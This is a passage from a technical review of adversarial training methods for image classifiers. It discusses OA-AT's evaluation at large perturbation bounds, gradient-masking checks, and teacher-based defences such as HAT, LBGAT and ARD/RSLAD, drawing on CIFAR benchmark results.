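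The pattern is the same on CIFAR-100, where the oracle terms raised clean accuracy from 57.77% to 60.27% and accuracy at 8/255 from 25.92% to 26.41%, but lowered both scores at 16/255. The CIFAR-10 WideResNet is a partial exception. Adding the LPIPS penalty raised its clean accuracy by 1.9 points and slightly lowered its accuracy under GAMA-PGD at 16/255, but raised its accuracy under Square from 36.68% to 36.93%.

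A defender can also trade robustness for clean accuracy without an oracle, by lowering the weight β in the TRADES loss. The ablation doesn't show whether the oracle terms do more than this. It would be more convincing if it included a network with the growing bound, no oracle terms, and β low enough to bring clean accuracy to 80%. If that network scored below 51.40% at 8/255, the oracle terms would have achieved something that lowering β could not.

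The gain of 0.9 points at 8/255 is also no larger than the effect of some details unrelated to the oracle. When Addepalli and colleagues stopped doubling the perturbation in the weight-perturbation step, accuracy at 8/255 fell from 51.40% to 50.50%. In the run that used the KL divergence instead of the cross-entropy, which the paper describes inconsistently, it fell to 49.77%, slightly below AWP's 50.06%, even though both oracle terms were kept. Increasing the bound from a starting value of zero lowered accuracy by 0.6 points.

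Each of these changes worsened the result at 8/255. This is the expected result if the designers tuned the full method more carefully than the reduced versions, so some of the 0.9 points may reflect tuning. But OA-AT does not seem to need new settings for each dataset. On SVHN, it scored 78.16% under GAMA-PGD at 4/255 with the settings from CIFAR-10 and 78.37% after tuning.

### Query attacks in place of human labels

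A fair test at 16/255 would count only the network's errors on Oracle-Invariant images, which people still label as they did before the attack. Addepalli and colleagues used the Square and RayS attacks and treated every image these produced as Oracle-Invariant, without collecting human labels.

They reasoned that the changes should look like noise because these attacks never use the network's gradients. Such changes are unlikely to make a deer appear in a picture of a frog, but they can still obscure the frog, particularly if the picture has low contrast.

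In the supplement's sample images, the OA-AT network classifies one frog as a deer after a Square attack at every bound from 8/255 to 24/255. If a gradient attack at 24/255 had produced the same prediction, OA-AT's training procedure would have treated it as a sign that people might also see a deer.

As Tramèr and colleagues found with digits, it's hard to automate the search for perturbations that change the correct label. It's equally hard to confirm automatically that an attack hasn't changed that label. Having people label a few hundred of the Square images would have given at least a rough error rate for the substitute.

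The substitute also makes the network look more robust. At 16/255, the OA-AT ResNet-18 scored 29.56% under Square and RayS together but 22.05% under AutoAttack. The 7.5-point difference comes from images that the network misclassifies under gradient attacks but not under the query attacks. The gradient attack may have changed what a person would see in some of these images, and in others it may have found a harmless-looking perturbation that random search missed. Only the second group should count against the network, and measuring its size would require human labels.

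The choice of attack matters less in the comparison with AWP. The OA-AT WideResNet leads AWP by 4.4 points under the query attacks (14% of AWP's score) and by 3.5 points under AutoAttack (15%). If OA-AT were much better than AWP at distinguishing the two kinds of perturbation, we would expect its relative lead to be clearly larger under the query attacks.

The ablation gives somewhat better evidence that the oracle terms work as intended. Adding them reduced accuracy at 16/255 by about 9% of its previous value under GAMA-PGD and by about 3% under Square. This pattern fits a network that has become more likely to change its prediction when the image changes, but it also fits one that has become slightly less robust in general, if its new weaknesses are easier to find with gradients than by random search.

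Addepalli and colleagues also attacked both networks at 16/255 using PGD with an LPIPS penalty, then repeated the test with heavier penalties to make the perturbations less visible. OA-AT was more accurate than AWP in all these tests, but it had the advantage of having trained on this kind of attack. OA-AT also did better under the alternative penalty, which is based on a network that recognises perturbations shaped like the image. That penalty was not part of OA-AT's final training procedure.

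### The contrast test

Addepalli and colleagues used contrast as another substitute for human labels, because low-contrast images change class at smaller perturbation bounds than high-contrast ones. If OA-AT is specifically better on Oracle-Invariant images, its lead over AWP should be larger on high-contrast images, even under gradient attacks.

They computed the contrast of each image in three steps:

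1. For each pixel, measure how far its value deviates from the average in each of the three colour channels, and take the mean of the three deviations.
2. Keep the 20% of pixels with the largest deviations, which is about 205 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image.
3. Compute the variance of the values of these pixels in each channel, and average the three variances.

Suppose half of the selected pixels have the value 30 and the other half 230, in every channel. Each is 100 away from the mean of 130, so the variance is 100² = 10,000. In a misty picture where the selected values are 110 and 150, the variance is 20² = 400.

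The measure can go wrong when the selected pixels are all alike. If a white bird covers a quarter of an otherwise black picture, the white pixels deviate most from the average, so they make up the whole selection. Their variance is zero, so the measure gives a picture with stark contrast a value of zero. Photographs are seldom so uniform, but a bright object on a large dark background could still receive a misleadingly low value.

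Addepalli and colleagues sorted the test images into ten bins by contrast and plotted OA-AT's lead over AWP in each bin. The lead grew with contrast on several datasets. They concluded that OA-AT is more robust to Oracle-Invariant attacks but not to Oracle-Sensitive ones.

The result fits that conclusion but has other possible explanations. At a large bound, both networks may misclassify nearly all low-contrast images, so neither could lead by much. The bins may also contain different mixtures of classes. In the supplement's samples from CIFAR-10, 14 of the 21 low-contrast images are labelled "aeroplane", compared with 3 of the 21 high-contrast ones. A lead that varies between bins could therefore partly reflect which classes OA-AT handles well. Comparing the networks within each class would remove the effect of class mixture, and human labels for a sample from each bin would show how well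 contrast predicts whether people see a change in what the image shows.

### Checks for gradient masking

The OA-AT results at 8/255 hold up well under stronger attacks. After training, the network makes its predictions alone, without the LPIPS calculation or a second image, so an attacker can compute its gradients in the ordinary way. Addepalli and colleagues ran nine attacks on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, among them these six:

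| Attack at 8/255 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 50.88% |
| GAMA-MT, which aims at each wrong class in turn | 50.90% |
| Logit scaling, which counters inflated logits | 51.26% |
| GAMA-PGD, 100 steps | 51.40% |
| PGD, 50 steps, 1,000 restarts | 55.37% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 56.15% |

OA-AT's robust accuracy was lowest under AutoAttack. It was about five points higher under PGD, even with 1,000 steps. That gap is not suspicious in itself, because Croce and Hein had found a similar average gap between cross-entropy attacks and attacks on the difference between logits. Evaluating OA-AT with PGD alone would have overstated its robustness, and adding steps would not have corrected the error.

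It was also reassuring that query attacks were weaker than the best gradient attacks and that accuracy under PGD fell to zero as the bound grew. These checks are not conclusive, but several strong attacks gave closely matching results, which makes a large hidden weakness at 8/255 unlikely.

### Independent tests and later work

Addepalli and colleagues published their trained networks with the code, so others could attack the networks. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) tested the two CIFAR-100 networks with a faster alternative to AutoAttack. Robust accuracy fell only from 30.35% to 30.31% for the WideResNet and from 27.14% to 27.09% for the PreActResNet-18.

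RobustBench confirmed the CIFAR-10 WideResNet's robust accuracy of 58.04% at 8/255 and lists the ResNet-18 at 51.06%, compared with 50.88% in the paper. As of April 2026, the leaderboard recorded no stronger attack on either network. The WideResNet ranked 39th, behind many networks trained on extra or synthetic images. It had the highest robust accuracy of the listed WideResNet-34-10 networks trained without such images.

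OA-AT's position on CIFAR-100 is weaker. Its WideResNet ranked 25th on RobustBench in April 2026. Seven networks of the same size had higher robust accuracy and, like OA-AT's, were listed as using no extra or synthetic images. The best of the seven, trained with a loss called decoupled KL divergence, reached 32.52%.

*Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022), by some of the same researchers, introduced DAJAT, a way to train on more strongly altered images. It offered a better trade-off than OA-AT on CIFAR-10 as well. On RobustBench, its ResNet-18 has 85.71% clean and 52.48% robust accuracy, both higher than OA-AT's. Its WideResNet has 3.4 points more clean accuracy than OA-AT's and 0.2 points less robust accuracy. Adding DAJAT to OA-AT raised both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 1.5 points over OA-AT alone.

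The DAJAT paper also shows how much OA-AT depends on the length of training. It reports an AutoAttack accuracy of 55.93% at 8/255 for the OA-AT WideResNet after 110 epochs, about two points below the 58.04% after 200 epochs. That difference is as large as OA-AT's lead over AWP, so comparing the two methods means little unless both train for the same number of epochs. In the original comparison, both trained for 200.

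More recent papers do not always include OA-AT among their baselines. *AdaGAT* (2025), which trains a network with the help of a second, guiding network, compared its method with PGD, TRADES and four others, but not with OA-AT. It reported 53.59% accuracy under AutoAttack for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, well below OA-AT's 58.04%. The two papers used different training procedures, so the gap is weak evidence about the value of a guide network.

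RobustBench tests these networks only at 8/255, and no outside group appears to have published a test of OA-AT at 16/255. Another group's results for plain PGD training allow a rough comparison at that bound. *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization* (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD at several bounds and attacked each at its own training bound. AutoAttack accuracy was 46.95% at 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255 and 22.29% at 16/255. The OA-AT ResNet-18 scored 22.05% at 16/255, about the same as plain PGD training.

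The loss of clean accuracy that OA-AT addresses persists, at least in methods that save time by training with attacks that need less computation. In *SORA* (2026), raising the training bound from 8/255 to 16/255 reduced the clean accuracy of one such method on CIFAR-10 from 79.90% to 67.66%, and that of N-FGSM from 79.05% to 61.20%. ATAS kept 83.89% clean accuracy at 16/255, but its accuracy under ten-step PGD was only 8.86%.

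## Teachers trained only on unperturbed images

OA-AT takes its targets from the network being trained. Other defences take them from a second network trained only on unperturbed images, even though such a network is very easy to fool. In *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained one on CIFAR-10 that reached 95.80% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy at a perturbation bound of about 8/255.

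A network trained only on unperturbed images can still be a good teacher, because an attack spoils the teacher's answer only if the teacher receives the attacked image. Most of these methods give the teacher the clean image, and standard-trained networks classify clean images more accurately than adversarially trained ones. A TRADES network with the same architecture classified 84.92% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, eleven points below the standard-trained network. On CIFAR-100 the gap was 22 points.

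One method below does give the teacher perturbed images, but the attack generates them using the student's gradients, and adversarial examples fool other networks less often than the network they target.

The teacher's accuracy on labelled training images matters less than these figures suggest, because the correct labels are already available. The teacher can still add information about how the classes relate. Cui and colleagues give the example of a dog that looks like a cat. A standard-trained network may give "cat" a probability of 0.5, which is understandable, while an adversarially trained one may confidently answer "truck".

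### Helper-based adversarial training

The margin of an image is its distance from the decision boundary, where the network's prediction changes. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that adversarial training increases this margin more than necessary in some of the directions that attacks take, and that this lowers clean accuracy. Their remedy, Helper-based Adversarial Training (HAT), adds deliberately mislabelled images to the training set. Yang, Kong and Kim (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, write its loss as TRADES plus a third term:

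$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+r)\big)+\gamma\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x+2r),\,\hat{y}\big),\qquad \hat{y}=\arg\max f_{\mathrm{std}}(x+r)$$

Here r is the perturbation found by attacking the student, and f_std is a standard-trained network whose weights stay fixed. The student receives the helper image x + 2r, whose label ŷ is the class that f_std ranks first at x + r.

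Suppose the attack moves a frog image 8 units towards "deer", and the student's boundary in that direction is 20 units away. Robustness at a bound of 8 doesn't need a boundary that far out, and the extra distance takes space from the deer class. If the standard-trained network classifies the attacked image x + r as "deer", the helper image at 16 units gets that label, and the third term moves the boundary to within 16 units. The second term still penalises any change of prediction at 8 units, so the two terms favour a boundary between 8 and 16.

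If the perturbation does not change the standard-trained network's prediction, the helper label remains "frog". The third term then trains the student to predict "frog" at 16 units and may push the boundary further out. HAT therefore reduces the margin only where the student's adversarial example transfers to the teacher. A very robust teacher would be a poor choice because it would usually still predict the original label.

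HAT labels its helper examples with the prediction that a fixed, standard-trained network makes at x + r. OA-AT instead takes part of its target from the current student's prediction at a larger perturbation bound.

*HALO* (2025), a paper on recognising inputs unlike the training data, describes HAT as having a better trade-off than TRADES at similar robust accuracy. Two independent comparisons agree, with one exception. Yang and colleagues trained WideResNets, and Al-Najjar, Megyeri and Jelasity (2024), in *Adversarial Training without Hard Labels*, trained ResNet-18s. Both groups averaged their results over three runs.

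| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy, TRADES | Clean accuracy, HAT | AutoAttack, TRADES | AutoAttack, HAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 85.86% | 86.98% | 54.31% | 54.63% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.09% | 85.45% | 50.26% | 49.68% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | 62.23% | 60.42% | 29.07% | 29.42% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 57.23% | 58.39% | 23.83% | 23.78% |

HAT gained between 1.1 and 1.4 points of clean accuracy in three of the four cases and lost 1.8 in the other. Its robust accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of that of TRADES in all four.

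The helper images may not have produced all of HAT's gains. Al-Najjar and colleagues followed the original papers' recommendations and set β to 5 for TRADES, but to 2.5 for HAT on CIFAR-10 and 3.5 on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues showed that lowering β by itself raises clean accuracy, so part of HAT's gain on the ResNet-18 could come from its smaller β. A TRADES run with β at 2.5 would have shown how much.

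A defence can also achieve a similar improvement without a teacher. Yang and colleagues' method, ARoW, keeps the TRADES loss but gives more weight to images on which the attack has made the correct class less probable. It also moves a little probability from the correct class to the others in the clean images' labels. ARoW beat HAT both on clean images and under AutoAttack. Its clean and AutoAttack accuracies were 87.65% and 55.15% on CIFAR-10, and 62.38% and 30.42% on CIFAR-100. Yang and colleagues may have tuned their own method more carefully than HAT, but the result makes it harder to attribute HAT's success to its teacher.

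*Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) also independently found excessive margin in adversarial directions, and presents it as one cause of the conflict between clean and robust accuracy. Its method also uses a teacher to keep the margin moderate.

### Matching a standard-trained network's logits

HAT uses only the teacher's top class. Cui and colleagues use all of its logits. In the simpler of their two methods, Boundary Guided Adversarial Training (BGAT), the trainer first trains a standard network g and fixes its weights. The student then minimises

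$$\mathrm{MSE}\big(z_\theta(x+\delta),\; z_g(x)\big)$$

where z stands for the logits and MSE is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences. The student receives the perturbed image and the teacher the clean one. There is no cross-entropy term for the student, so the dataset's labels reach it only through the teacher and through the attack.

An invented example shows how this loss differs from the KL divergence. Suppose the teacher's logits for frog, deer and truck are (6, 3, 0) on the clean image, and the student's are (2, 4, 1) on the perturbed image. The mean squared error is (16 + 1 + 1)/3 = 6, and its gradient with respect to the student's logits is (−2.67, 0.67, 0.67), so gradient descent lowers the deer and truck logits equally. The corresponding probabilities are (0.950, 0.047, 0.002) for the teacher and (0.114, 0.844, 0.042) for the student. The gradient of KL(target‖prediction)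 is (−0.84, 0.80, 0.04), so gradient descent hardly changes the truck logit. Matching logits therefore also trains the student to reproduce the teacher's ranking of classes to which the teacher assigns very low probability.

The student never trains on the clean image directly. Cui and colleagues argue that it learns to classify clean images anyway, because the attack picks a high-loss image from the box. If the student classifies that image correctly, it should also correctly classify the clean image at the centre, which is easier.

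A teacher trained without regard to robustness may draw boundaries that no robust student can reproduce. Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training (LBGAT) therefore trains both networks together:

$$\mathrm{MSE}\big(z_\theta(x+\delta),\; z_g(x)\big)+\mathrm{CE}\big(g(x),\,y\big)$$

The first term now updates both networks, pulling the student's logits on the perturbed image and the teacher's logits on the clean image towards each other. The second term keeps the teacher accurate. After training, only the student makes predictions.

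On CIFAR-100, ordinary PGD training had 60.90% clean accuracy and 27.46% robust accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack. BGAT raised these to 67.72% and 30.20%, and LBGAT to 66.29% and 34.30%. BGAT's teacher was an ensemble of two large networks, while LBGAT's was a ResNet-18, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of joint training. The results still suggest that a stronger classifier isn't necessarily a better teacher for robustness.

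Cui and colleagues also tested LBGAT within the TRADES procedure, with and without the TRADES divergence term. These are the results for WideResNets under AutoAttack, where "weight" is the weight of that term:

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, weight 1 | 88.64% | 48.11% | 62.37% | 22.24% |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 84.92% | 52.64% | 56.50% | 26.87% |
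| LBGAT, weight 0 | 88.22% | 52.86% | 70.03% | 27.05% |
| LBGAT, weight 6 | 81.98% | 53.14% | 60.43% | 29.34% |

The two TRADES rows provide the comparison that is missing for HAT. On CIFAR-10, TRADES with a weight of 1 has about the same clean accuracy as LBGAT without the divergence term, but its robust accuracy is nearly five points lower. In these runs, lowering the TRADES weight did not match LBGAT's combination of clean and robust accuracy.

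The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. On CIFAR-100, LBGAT's clean accuracy is 13.5 points higher than TRADES's at similar robustness. But Yang and colleagues later got 62.23% clean and 29.07% robust accuracy from TRADES with the same architecture. Against that baseline, LBGAT without the divergence term gains about eight points of clean accuracy and loses two points of robustness, while the more robust version of LBGAT has no clear advantage. This comparison is rough because the two groups trained their models differently.

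LBGAT's lead over TRADES also depends on the attack used for evaluation. On CIFAR-100, LBGAT without the divergence term led by 2.1 points under PGD but only 0.2 under AutoAttack.

Three variations indicate which parts of LBGAT matter:

- Adding a cross-entropy loss on the student's perturbed images lowered robust accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 from 57.55% to 55.50%, while clean accuracy barely changed. The original label seems to have interfered with the teacher's logits.
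- Replacing the mean squared error with the KL divergence lowered robust accuracy to 56.10%.
- On CIFAR-100, Cui and colleagues let the student and teacher share their convolutional weights, which make up most of each network. Clean accuracy fell by five points and accuracy under AutoAttack by three, so the teacher apparently has to be a separate network.

Al-Najjar and colleagues returned to a fixed teacher and removed the original labels from both the loss and the attack. Their student's loss has three parts:

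$$\beta\Big[\mathrm{MSE}\big(z_\theta(x),z_g(x)\big)+\mathrm{MSE}\big(z_\theta(x+\delta),z_g(x)\big)\Big]+\mathrm{MSE}\big(z_\theta(x),z_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

The terms in brackets pull the student's logits on both images towards the teacher's logits on the clean one. The last term reduces the difference between the student's two sets of logits, and the attack maximises that difference. The teacher has the same architecture as the student and takes little compute to train. Al-Najjar and colleagues say a robust teacher takes about ten times as much.

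With β set to 0.2, the ResNet-18 reached 86.33% clean accuracy and 50.56% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and 62.25% and 24.20% on CIFAR-100. Compared with TRADES trained under the same settings, clean accuracy was 2.2 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 5.0 points higher on CIFAR-100, and robust accuracy was 0.3 and 0.4 points higher. These results support the finding of Cui and colleagues that a standard-trained teacher can preserve clean accuracy without making the student less robust, and that the benefit is larger on CIFAR-100. The benefit may be larger there because a teacher can convey more relations between classes when there are a hundred of them, though neither study tested that explanation.

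When Al-Najjar and colleagues increased the teacher's influence by raising β from 0.05 to 0.4, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 81.12% to 87.71%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 50.90% to 48.97%. Logits weren't always the better target, since the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, 25.09%, came from a version that matched probabilities.

They expected soft labels to help with classes that resemble other classes, and the spread of results across classes fits this. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of clean accuracy between classes was 6.9 points for their method and 9.0 for TRADES. For robust accuracy, it was 16.0 and 17.0 points, respectively.

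### Labels for images that have none

A standard-trained teacher has a more direct use when images come without labels. Extra images should reduce overfitting, and unlabelled photographs are much cheaper than labelled ones. In 2019, Carmon and colleagues and, separately, Uesato and colleagues proposed using them in adversarial training. *Improving Neural Network Robustness via Persistency of Excitation* (2021) describes a version called robust self-training, which works in three steps:

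1. Train a standard classifier on the labelled images.
2. Run it on the unlabelled images and record its top class for each one. This is the pseudo-label.
3. Train the robust network on these images and pseudo-labels with the TRADES loss.

Some pseudo-labels will be wrong. If the classifier is 95% accurate on the new images, it will mislabel about 25,000 out of 500,000. The real number could be higher, because automatically collected images may differ from the ones the classifier trained on, and some may belong to none of the classes.

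How much a wrong label hurts depends partly on the loss. PGD training would apply the label to the whole box of perturbed images, whereas TRADES applies it only to the clean image. But if the student learns the wrong class for the clean image, the divergence term in TRADES trains it to predict that class for the perturbed versions too.

A pseudo-label also omits the teacher's uncertainty. If the teacher's prediction is (0.48, 0.47, 0.05), the pseudo-label is (1, 0, 0), the same as for an image the teacher classifies with high confidence. The trainer can discard such images or use the probabilities as a soft label. Using soft labels keeps more images but also keeps any systematic confusion between two classes.

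Later work generated the extra images with diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into images. If the model accepts a class as input, that class can serve as the label. Otherwise, a classifier has to label the image. In both cases, nobody checks that the label matches the image.

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a scaling formula that predicts how much extra generated images improve robustness. For a network of fixed size and images of ideal quality, going from 10 million to 100 million images lowers the predicted loss by 0.10, which corresponds to about 7.5 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The next tenfold increase adds only about 4.4 points. These predictions cover the effect of adding images, not of improving the teacher.

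### A clean teacher and a robust teacher

A standard-trained network is the better teacher on clean images, but it has no useful answer for images that fool it. Some methods therefore add a second, adversarially trained teacher. The student learns from the standard-trained teacher on clean images and from the robust one on perturbed images:

$$w_{\mathrm{nat}}\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x),\,T_{\mathrm{clean}}(x)\big)+w_{\mathrm{adv}}\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,T_{\mathrm{rob}}(x+\delta)\big)$$

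The cross-entropy here compares the student's probabilities with a soft label. This is how Takahashi and colleagues restate the loss of B-MTARD (2024), a balanced successor to the multi-teacher method MTARD. B-MTARD adjusts two things during training.

The first is the pair of weights. Each update moves each weight 2.5% of the way towards a new value, chosen to balance how fast the student learns from the two teachers, so the influence of an old value halves after about 27 updates.

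The second is the temperature of each teacher's softmax. B-MTARD compares the entropy of the teacher's and student's predictions on the same image, where entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability. It raises the temperature by 0.001 if the teacher's prediction is more concentrated and lowers it by 0.001 otherwise. This matters most for a standard-trained teacher whose predictions are almost one-hot.

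Takahashi and colleagues fixed the weights at 0.1 for the clean teacher and 0.9 for the robust one. They started from information bottleneck distillation (IBD), in which a single robust teacher supplies both the soft labels and a target for the student's intermediate features, the activations of its inner layers. The name refers to the idea that a network should keep only the information in the image that it needs for the answer. Their first variant, double distillation, replaces the soft labels for clean images with those of a standard-trained teacher. The second, joint distillation, also makes the student match that teacher's features.

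They also tried joint distillation with B-MTARD's balancing. On CIFAR-10, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBD, robust teacher only | 83.62% | 60.65% | 54.69% | 51.78% |
| Double distillation | 84.08% | 60.84% | 54.71% | 51.69% |
| Joint distillation | 84.02% | 60.86% | 54.77% | 51.89% |
| Joint distillation with balancing | 86.77% | 60.86% | 52.55% | 47.14% |
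| B-MTARD | 89.52% | 60.31% | 50.91% | 45.12% |

At a weight of 0.1, the clean teacher adds less than half a point of clean accuracy and leaves robustness about the same. Balancing adds 2.7 points of clean accuracy but lowers accuracy under AutoAttack by 4.7 points. B-MTARD gains more clean accuracy and loses more robustness. Its clean accuracy is the highest in the table, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is below the 47.76% that Takahashi and colleagues report for plain PGD training. Almost none of this loss appears under FGSM, so testing with that attack alone would have made B-MTARD look clearly superior.

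Takahashi and colleagues rank the methods by the harmonic mean of clean and robust accuracy, 2ab/(a + b), which penalises a low value of either. Under AutoAttack, joint distillation scores 64.16, IBD 63.96 and B-MTARD 60.00. Joint distillation's lead over IBD disappears when each method uses its best weight on perturbed images. Joint distillation does best at 0.9, but lowering IBD's weight from 0.9 to 0.85 raises its score to 64.19. Under PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack, joint distillation keeps a small lead.

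The clean teacher was more useful to larger students. A student with 21 million weights reached 85.08% clean accuracy with joint distillation, compared with 83.93% with IBD, and was only 0.2 points less accurate under AutoAttack. For a student with 1 million weights, joint distillation gave 0.7 points more clean accuracy than IBD but 0.7 points less accuracy under AutoAttack. A small student may lack the capacity to learn from two teachers that have learned different things. Training with the second teacher also took about one and a half times as long as IBD, which took 260 minutes.

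## Robust teachers shown the clean image

Two methods train a small student with a single large, adversarially trained teacher. The teacher makes a prediction on the clean image, and the student learns to match that prediction on the perturbed one. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first method, ARD. *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (Zi, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) followed with Robust Soft Label Adversarial Distillation (RSLAD), which drops the dataset's labels from the student's training.

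A good teacher makes the student substantially more robust. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 scored 45.83% under AutoAttack after PGD training, 49.19% after ARD and 51.49% after RSLAD. But ARD and RSLAD both do worse than TRADES, which needs no separate teacher, when they use some of the most robust teachers now available.

### Distillation on clean images alone

Adversarial training is slow, so Goldblum and colleagues first tested whether a student could become robust without it, using ordinary distillation on clean images. Their main student was MobileNetV2, a 2.3-million-weight network designed for phones. They attacked the trained students with 20-step PGD at 8/255.

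| Dataset and teacher | Teacher, PGD | Student | Student, clean | Student, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard-trained ResNet-18 | 0.0% | MobileNetV2 | 93.53% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-trained ResNet-18 | 44.46% | ResNet-18 | 76.13% | 40.13% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-trained ResNet-18 | 44.46% | MobileNetV2 | 76.86% | 38.21% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-trained WideResNet | 45.75% | MobileNetV2 | 92.49% | 5.46% |
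| CIFAR-10, TRADES WideResNet | 56.61% | MobileNetV2 | 85.6% | 21.69% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD-trained WideResNet | 28.36% | MobileNetV2 | 25.54% | 1.30% |

The ResNet-18 teacher passed on most of its robustness to students trained without adversarial examples. The WideResNet teachers were more robust but passed on much less.

On CIFAR-10, the student of the PGD-trained WideResNet had a clean accuracy eight points higher than its teacher's (84.41%). A large network can fit its training images very closely, so the teacher's predictions on them may have been nearly one-hot. The student would then have learned much the same thing as from the ordinary labels. This can't be the whole explanation, since the CIFAR-100 student had low accuracy on clean images too.

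Giving hard labels even a small weight in the student's loss removed most of its robustness. When Goldblum and colleagues gave them a nominal weight of 1%, robust accuracy fell from 38.21% to 28.36%. At 5%, robust accuracy was down to 9.65%, and clean accuracy had risen to 91.58%.

### The ARD loss

ARD adds an attack on the student. Write f for the student, T for the teacher and τ for the softmax temperature, which divides the logits of both networks during training. The student minimises

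$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta^{\tau}(x),\,y\big)+\alpha\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta^{\tau}(x+\delta),\,T^{\tau}(x)\big)$$

where δ comes from ten steps of PGD that maximise the student's cross-entropy with the label y.

The first term is the ordinary training loss on the clean image with its hard label. The second moves the student's prediction on the perturbed image towards the teacher's prediction on the clean one. By default α is 1, which removes the first term, so the hard label affects training only through the attack.

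The temperature τ is 30 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on CIFAR-100. Dividing the logits by τ shrinks the gradient by a factor of roughly τ², and the factor τ² in the loss compensates for this. A high temperature also gives unlikely classes more weight in training. In the earlier example of logit matching, the logits for frog, deer and truck are (6, 3, 0) for the teacher and (2, 4, 1) for the student. With the target first in the KL divergence, the gradient with respect to the student's logits is (−0.84, 0.80, 0.04) at τ = 1 and (−1.13, 0.60, 0.54) at τ = 30. At the higher temperature, training lowers the truck logit almost as strongly as the deer logit, as it does when Cui and colleagues match logits directly.

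Temperature in ARD doesn't hide the gradients by inflating the logits, as it does in defensive distillation. An ARD teacher trains at temperature 1, so its logits are of ordinary size, and a student that matches it at τ = 30 needs logits of the same size.

Because the teacher receives only clean images, researchers can compute its predictions in advance. Random crops and flips complicate this slightly, since each altered version of an image needs its own prediction. When Goldblum and colleagues gave the teacher the perturbed image instead, the student's clean and robust accuracy both fell.

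### Results for small students

These are MobileNetV2 students on CIFAR-10, again under 20 steps of PGD:

| Training | Teacher | Clean accuracy | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | none | 80.50% | 46.90% |
| TRADES | none | 83.59% | 44.79% |
| ARD | TRADES WideResNet | 82.63% | 50.42% |
| ARD, α = 0.95 | TRADES WideResNet | 84.70% | 46.28% |
| ARD | PGD-trained ResNet-18 | 79.47% | 50.22% |
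| ARD | standard-trained ResNet-18 | 84.18% | 44.61% |

ARD raised robust accuracy by 3.5 points and clean accuracy by two points over PGD training. On CIFAR-100, with α at 0.93, robust accuracy rose from 22.80% to 27.64%, close to the teacher's 28.36%, and clean accuracy stayed about the same.

The two robust teachers differ by twelve points under PGD, yet their students differ by only 0.2. The ResNet-18's student is also nearly six points more robust than its teacher. So ARD does more than copy the teacher's robustness. The student is also trained on attacks made against it, and the teacher's predictions seem to make that training work better.

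The values of α are misleading when the loss includes a hard-label term. Zi and colleagues note on their code page that PyTorch's KL function divides by the number of classes by default, and that this affects ARD. With CIFAR-10's ten classes, a nominal weight of 0.95 on the teacher's term is effectively 0.095, against 0.05 on the hard label, so the ratio is about two to one instead of nineteen to one.

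Goldblum and colleagues ran a PGD attack with 1,000 steps, and ARD kept its lead, with 49.98% against 46.51%. They did not use AutoAttack, which appeared the following year. Later tests with AutoAttack gave mixed results. Zi and colleagues measured a two-point lead for ARD over PGD training with MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10. In *DARD*, Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a ResNet-56 to teach a ResNet-18 and found ARD slightly behind PGD training on CIFAR-10 (45.78% against 46.63%) and slightly ahead on CIFAR-100 (21.54% against 20.85%).

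### What RSLAD changes

RSLAD keeps ARD's basic arrangement and replaces the hard label wherever it remains:

| Part of the objective | ARD | RSLAD |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the clean image, weight 1 − α | CE(f(x), y) | KL(f(x), T(x)) |
| Loss on the perturbed image, weight α | τ² · KL(f(x + δ), T(x)) | KL(f(x + δ), T(x)) |
| What the attack maximises | CE(f(x + δ), y) | KL(f(x + δ), T(x)) |
| Temperature | 30 or 5 | 1 |

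Both papers write the KL divergence with the student's prediction first, though this may again reflect PyTorch's argument order. RSLAD did best with the perturbed image weighted five times as heavily as the clean one (α = 5/6), but raising the perturbed image's weight beyond equality changed robustness little.

The RSLAD attack maximizes the divergence between teacher and student, with the target first, so it increases the student's disagreement with the teacher, which need not be a mistake. Suppose the teacher's prediction for a frog image is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for frog, deer and truck, and the student currently predicts (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). ARD's attack follows the gradient (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1), which makes the student less sure of "frog". The RSLAD attack follows (0.2, −0.2, 0), which makes the student more sure of "frog" and moves it further from the teacher. In practice, the largest disagreement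 in the box will usually be a wrong answer, since the divergence grows without limit as the student's probability for "frog" approaches zero.

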